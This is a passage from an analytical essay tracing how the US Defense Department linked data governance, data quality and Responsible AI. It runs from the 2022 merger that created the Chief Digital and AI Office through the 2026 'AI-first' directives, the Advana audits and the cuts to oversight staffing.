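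Spirk came closer to an argument about trust. Speaking to the Defense Writers Group (2022) that January, he said that DoD had to create "repeatable, testable and trusted" data workflows. But he was answering a question about competition with China and introduced the point with "It's about speed." He wanted trusted data so that commanders would not lose time. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Spirk Discusses DOD's 'Data-centric' Future*, he gave a similar reason for the merger, which would let DoD move "even more aggressively and faster" toward a future built around data.

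Representative James Langevin, the subcommittee chairman, made the clearest statement linking good data to the merger. Opening the May 2022 hearing, he said that good data principles had proved critical to "building useful artificial intelligence models," and that it therefore made sense to align teams that had worked separately. He spoke three months after the office opened, and his word "useful" sets a lower standard than "trustworthy."

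At the same hearing, Palmieri went through the five ethical principles without mentioning data under any of them, even "traceable." A few minutes earlier, she had described policies that would give the office access to data from across DoD. DoD was then in the last weeks of coordinating a strategy for carrying out the principles, and released it in June as the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*.

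### Authority, joint operations and China

The JAIC's weak authority is a plausible alternative explanation for the merger. The center had started out under the CIO in 2018, and RAND had recommended giving it authority to match its mission. But it had gained some authority before the merger. It had contracting authority by August 2021, and Breaking Defense reported that it had begun reporting to the deputy secretary in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) attributes the change in reporting line to the December 2021 memo, but Hicks cited existing law for the reporting line in that memo, which suggests that the earlier date is right.

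The JAIC still lacked the CDO's legal right to all DoD data. A House committee had wanted the fiscal 2021 defense act to "ensure data access and visibility" for the center, according to a document held by the National Security Archive. The merger put that right and the AI work under one official. It also gave the data office a head who reported directly to the deputy secretary, until DoD moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering in 2025. If the merger was a response to the JAIC's weak authority, it was therefore partly a response to a data problem, though the problem was access to data rather than assurance of its quality.

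JADC2 explains the urgency of the merger better than the form of the new office. Hicks used it to justify the data and AI teams in June 2021, and the official who briefed reporters in December wanted a "central advocate" who could work with the combatant commanders. But Deasy had named joint operations as his first priority when he was setting up the CDO's office under the CIO, so the same goal had been a reason for the arrangement that Hicks was now undoing.

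Competition with China has the same weakness, because a rival's progress is a reason to hurry with almost any reform. The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion* (2022) quotes a senior official calling the new office "a key part of our efforts to match that pacing threat." Norquist had defended the 2020 Data Strategy in similar terms without proposing a merger.

Integration has the most direct support as an explanation for the merger, because officials gave it as their reason and the duplicated work existed. Public justifications can leave out private motives, and the assessment that Hicks ordered for July 2021 would be better evidence of the choices she considered. But the new office's structure also supports this explanation. Sherman told the subcommittee that the office had five deputies, for acquisition, policy, enterprise capability, warfighting support and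 digital services, and a separate unit for Responsible AI under Pinelis. If DoD had merged the offices to make AI trustworthy through better data, some part of that structure would be expected to combine data work with Responsible AI.

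## 2023–2026: from quality data as the base to data access at speed

Craig Martell, the first permanent CDAO, brought data work and Responsible AI into one scheme. He joined DoD from Lyft, the ride-hailing company, to lead the merged office in June 2022. At first he thought his job was to give DoD's own staff tools for building models. By December he had concluded that they would usually ask contractors for a model instead, according to Breaking Defense's *No 'magical pixie dust'* (2022). "No vendor is going to label your data for you," he told a conference. His office would help units prepare labeled data for industry and monitor the models that came back. Three months later, Martell told a House subcommittee that improving data quality was the office's top priority (*Statement for the Record*, 2023).

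### The AI Hierarchy of Needs

DoD's November 2023 strategy included a version of Martell's scheme called the "AI Hierarchy of Needs." It is a pyramid with quality data at the base, analytics and metrics in the middle, and Responsible AI at the top. DoD used "Responsible AI" to mean designing, building, deploying and using AI in accordance with its five ethical principles. Data governance supports the two lower layers, while testing, evaluation and related checks support the top one.

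No earlier DoD strategy had come so close to claiming that trustworthy AI needs governed data. DoD reasoned that attention to data governance and quality could reduce certain risks, including the spread of unintended bias across the department. The pyramid shows testing only beside the top layer and doesn't connect it to data, although testers need governed data as much as developers do.

According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils New AI Adoption Strategy*, Martell told reporters that he meant the order of the pyramid logically and not as a timetable. "If you do not have high-quality data, AI is a fool's errand," he said. But DoD did not have to finish the base before starting on the top. It expected to improve its data partly by using them, which avoids a circular problem, since some of the most useful data come only from AI already in the field.

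An appendix to the strategy defines quality along seven dimensions. The table applies each to the hypothetical vehicle detector.

| Dimension | What the owner of the pictures would check |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The labels match what was really on the ground |
| Completeness | No expected entries are missing, and the pictures are broad enough for their purpose |
| Conformity | The files follow the agreed formats and standards |
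| Consistency | The same truck has the same label in every dataset |
| Uniqueness | Each sighting has one record, with no duplicates |
| Integrity | The pedigree is known, and nobody has altered or poisoned the data |
| Timeliness | The pictures become available soon enough to be useful |

The completeness check would catch a collection that showed only desert. The appendix also separates quality from the VAULTIS goals, which Martell had used to define quality in his testimony. A dataset can be easy to find and still be full of wrong labels. But DoD set no minimum score on any dimension. It left each service and agency to write its own quality guidance and measures, reasoning that quality depends on what local users need.

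Ownership would also be decentralized. The people who produced a dataset, rather than a central team, would manage it as a "product" for its users. Martell objected to calling data an asset, the term in the first principle of the 2020 strategy, because people guard assets. He wanted data that were correct, accessible and regularly updated, with an owner responsible for helping users succeed, according to AFCEA's *Quality Data and Validation Are Critical for AI*. The owner would publish a standard interface and a catalog entry, and the data would stay where they were. Martell proposed tying the owner's job rating to how well the data served other people. That would give the drone squadron a reason to tag its video for others, if someone enforced the rating.

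Breaking Defense's *‘Fight tonight’ vs ‘Getting it right’* reports that Martell told an industry conference that a large faction in DoD cared only about urgent needs. He said that "if we only cared about the fight tonight, data quality isn't that important." A contractor could always build a one-off system, but he objected that dozens of such systems cannot exchange data and that nobody can repair them once their inventors have moved on. This argument is about durability and cost, so someone who doubted that good data make AI safer could still accept all of it.

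### Why the data decrees were hard to carry out

The Defense Innovation Board's members and staff spent 90 days consulting almost 100 data leaders from across DoD, along with people from industry and universities, for *Building a DoD Data Economy* (January 2024). They concluded that access remained the central obstacle to using data. The 2021 data decrees had sped up central data management but had proved hard to carry out, which the board blamed on "unfocused implementation."

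Its more specific explanations are more useful. DoD's strategies described a goal without giving technical instructions for reaching it. Many systems near the front line had no interface through which other software could read their data, so an order to open the interface achieved nothing. Mailing a large dataset was sometimes the fastest way to move it. Defense contractors often lost revenue when they made their systems open, and DoD's contracts rarely rewarded them for it. Officials also tended to treat sharing as a security risk. One service member described airmen who brought in ideas for apps but went back to pen and paper after a cybersecurity official asked what would happen if the Russians got into the database.

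Most of this testimony is anonymous, and the board did not count how many people reported each problem, so the testimony can't be used to rank the obstacles. The board's questions were about access, and labeling and validation come up only briefly, among the tools that some respondents wanted. The board's main proposal was that Congress require every DoD contract to state the department's rights to the data involved.

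The board wrote that "DoD does not need more data strategies." It wanted senior leaders to carry out the existing ones and hold people accountable.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued another strategy, this time with deadlines. In a memo of January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told DoD to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He ordered the CDAO to enforce the data decrees and gave every part of DoD 30 days to deliver its current data catalogs. The CDAO could direct the release of any DoD data to a cleared user with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refused a CDAO request for data had seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would fix the problem or take it to the deputy secretary.

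These orders supplied the enforcement that the 2020 strategy and the 2021 decrees had lacked. Previously, a developer who wanted another command's winter video had to persuade its owner, but now the owner had to justify refusing if the CDAO asked for it. Hegseth's passage on data does not mention accuracy, labels or provenance, so the developer could receive the video quickly and still not know how it had been labeled.

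Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that DoD had to eliminate, along with authorizations to operate, contracting rules and obstacles to data sharing. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. Under the 2020 strategy, DoD would have used authorizations to operate to enforce data policy, but Hegseth regarded them mainly as a source of delay.

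Hegseth wrote that DoD must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," a phrase the memo does not define. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system do what people intend, and if Hegseth meant that, he was accepting some risk of misbehaving AI. But Pentagon officials more often use the word to mean agreement among offices, as Hicks did when she created the CDAO's post, so he may only have been telling people not to wait for every office to concur.

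DoD wanted data mainly for military advantage in 2020, 2023 and 2026. In 2020, it also wanted data to carry their pedigree, and in 2023 it made quality the foundation of everything else. In 2026, Hegseth wanted developers and operators to be able to "exploit" data, and he counted two decades of combat records among the advantages that no rival could copy. He also redefined Responsible AI, calling for models without "ideological 'tuning'" or vendors' restrictions on lawful military uses. His section on the subject did not mention the five ethical principles, though he did not revoke them.

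Data quality remained part of DoD's plans. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), a second memo of the same date from the deputy secretary's office, directed the CDAO to prioritize "quality assurance" of financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data to achieve a clean financial audit for fiscal 2028. Auditors will check those records, which gives DoD a reason to correct them that it does not have for image data such as pictures of trucks.

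There is a good case for Hegseth's approach. The Defense Innovation Board had found that access was the main obstacle, and requests alone had not removed it. Shanahan had expected AI projects to drive improvements in DoD's data. The 2023 strategy itself had proposed to manage risk through continuous deployment and learning instead of "flawless forecasting." Officials still cared about data quality, the base of the pyramid. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in May 2026 that none of DoD's AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order," according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

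But users can report only the errors they notice. An analyst will notice when the detector labels a camel as a truck but not when it misses a tank, an error that only a labeled test set would reveal. Hegseth wanted to base most future AI funding on measured usage and mission impact, and a detector that is confidently wrong could score well on usage for some time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, objected by appealing to DoD's own goal of speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in October 2026, said that DoD had to develop AI responsibly so that troops could adopt it quickly and with confidence.

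### Models that DoD did not train

Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and told the CDAO to make this a primary criterion for buying them. The first large platform for commercial models was GenAI.mil, which was meant for all three million DoD personnel and launched with Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work.

Martell had expected DoD to label the data and industry to train models on them, but the developer of a general-purpose model chooses the training data before DoD sees the product. DoD therefore cannot curate the data and usually cannot inspect them. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force told GAO its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. That is one reply in a survey of ten organizations, but it describes a problem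 for the "traceable" principle, which calls for auditable data sources.

DoD still controls the data with which it tests a model, and rapid updates make a good test set more valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the current model answers 90% of questions correctly and its replacement 88%. If testers put different questions to each version, they need about 1,900 per version before the two-point drop exceeds the 95% margin of error. They need far fewer if both versions answer the same questions. Let *d* be the share of questions that exactly one version gets right, and *δ* the difference in accuracy. The margin of error on the difference is then roughly

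1.96 × √((*d* − *δ*²)/*n*)

With *d* at 6% and *δ* at 2%, about 570 questions are enough, so a unit that keeps one well-labeled set can check each new release with little effort. The unit has to keep the questions secret because it cannot search the vendor's training data for leaked questions. Written answers also need human or automated graders who apply the same rule every time, as labelers must.

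DoD also controls the records that a model draws on to answer questions. A common design searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, adds them to the prompt, and has the model answer from them. In 2026, the CDAO moved its policy search to GenAI.mil from an older tool that had covered more than 50,000 defense documents. If a collection contains both a canceled regulation and its replacement, even a well-trained model may quote the canceled one. Martell had worried about the fluency of language models in 2023, saying that ChatGPT left him "scared to death" because users would believe answers that nobody had validated.

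Advana, DoD's department-wide data platform, grew from almost two petabytes of data in March 2023 to about 65.7 in May 2025. The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined how Advana received data from 387 non-financial systems. The CDAO's office had no sharing agreement with 78 of them. The office checked financial data but ran no platform-wide checks that incoming data were complete and accurate. Officials said they had not thought the federal requirements applied to every system, and cited staff shortages.

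The auditors did not examine the data themselves, so they showed that DoD had little assurance about its records, not that the records were wrong. Users of all three systems the auditors studied closely had written their own checks. The missing checks would have been fairly basic, on things like format and acceptable values, and would catch an impossible date but not a plausible false one. DoD did not agree to or did not fully address ten of the twelve recommendations. It rejected the call for agreements with all 78 systems and planned to write them only where data sharing was unusual.

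Access rights are the third thing DoD controls, and AI agents make them more important. An agent can search all of the million files a person has permission to read, when the person would open only a few. The Inspector General's auditors found that 26 of the 29 people who could change how Advana exchanged data with other systems lacked paperwork to support their access. Fourteen were contractors whose forms listed expiration dates that had passed, one of them in May 2019. Some may still have needed the access, but the office in charge could not show who should have it while Hegseth was telling DoD to open its data faster.

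### The offices that govern data and check AI

In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. He wanted to unify AI strategy and development, deliver AI faster and settle who would look after DoD's large AI platforms. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion" and quoted Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, who thought the force would take it to mean that AI "isn't a priority." Mapes disagreed, telling Federal News Network that the move had made AI more prominent and spared his office the work of running its own business staff.

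Both men have a point. The CDAO lost its direct reporting line to the deputy secretary, which matters in disputes with the services. But five months later, Hegseth gave the office stronger powers over other organizations' data than it had used when it reported directly to the deputy secretary.

The second memo of January 9 split Advana into three programs. One would run a common store of data, renamed the War Data Platform, and open it to AI agents and other applications. Another would serve the financial audit, and a third would move or close the remaining applications. According to Breaking Defense, Advana had grown out of the comptroller's attempt to reconcile incompatible databases, and other officials had found so many uses for it that it became overloaded. Defense One (2025) reported that the CDAO's leaders had already planned to split it in two, separating urgent military uses from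 slower business records, partly to make AI tools easier to introduce. Both plans kept the data connected, so the split did not undo the centralization that Hicks had ordered in 2021.

Responsible AI, the top of the pyramid, fared worse. A 2023 memo had authorized ten Responsible AI positions in the CDAO's office, including an ethicist. Only three were filled by February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office restructured after its move. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across DoD did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so part of the lapse came before both the move and Hegseth's memo. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 implementation plan were incomplete. DoD accepted GAO's recommendations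 to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem.

GAO also asked ten DoD organizations about one AI project each. Four said their projects had no requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects' outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). DoD had reported 378 uses of AI, so findings from these ten cannot be generalized to the rest.

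Independent testing of weapons shrank in the same period. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees testing of whether weapons work under realistic conditions, to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30. Staffing has partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more programs than they could handle, some outside their expertise. A stop-work order on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. Staff, who had an obvious interest in getting their colleagues back but were also best placed to judge the effects, warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults.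 Because the office oversees weapon systems, the cuts matter more for AI used in weapons, such as a vehicle detector on a drone, than for office chatbots.

In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language, and the CDAO's office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new name did not mark a technical milestone or change any existing regulation. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its programs would continue "uninterrupted." By late November, its redesigned website named only Stanley and Mapes, and outsiders could no longer look up who led Responsible AI.
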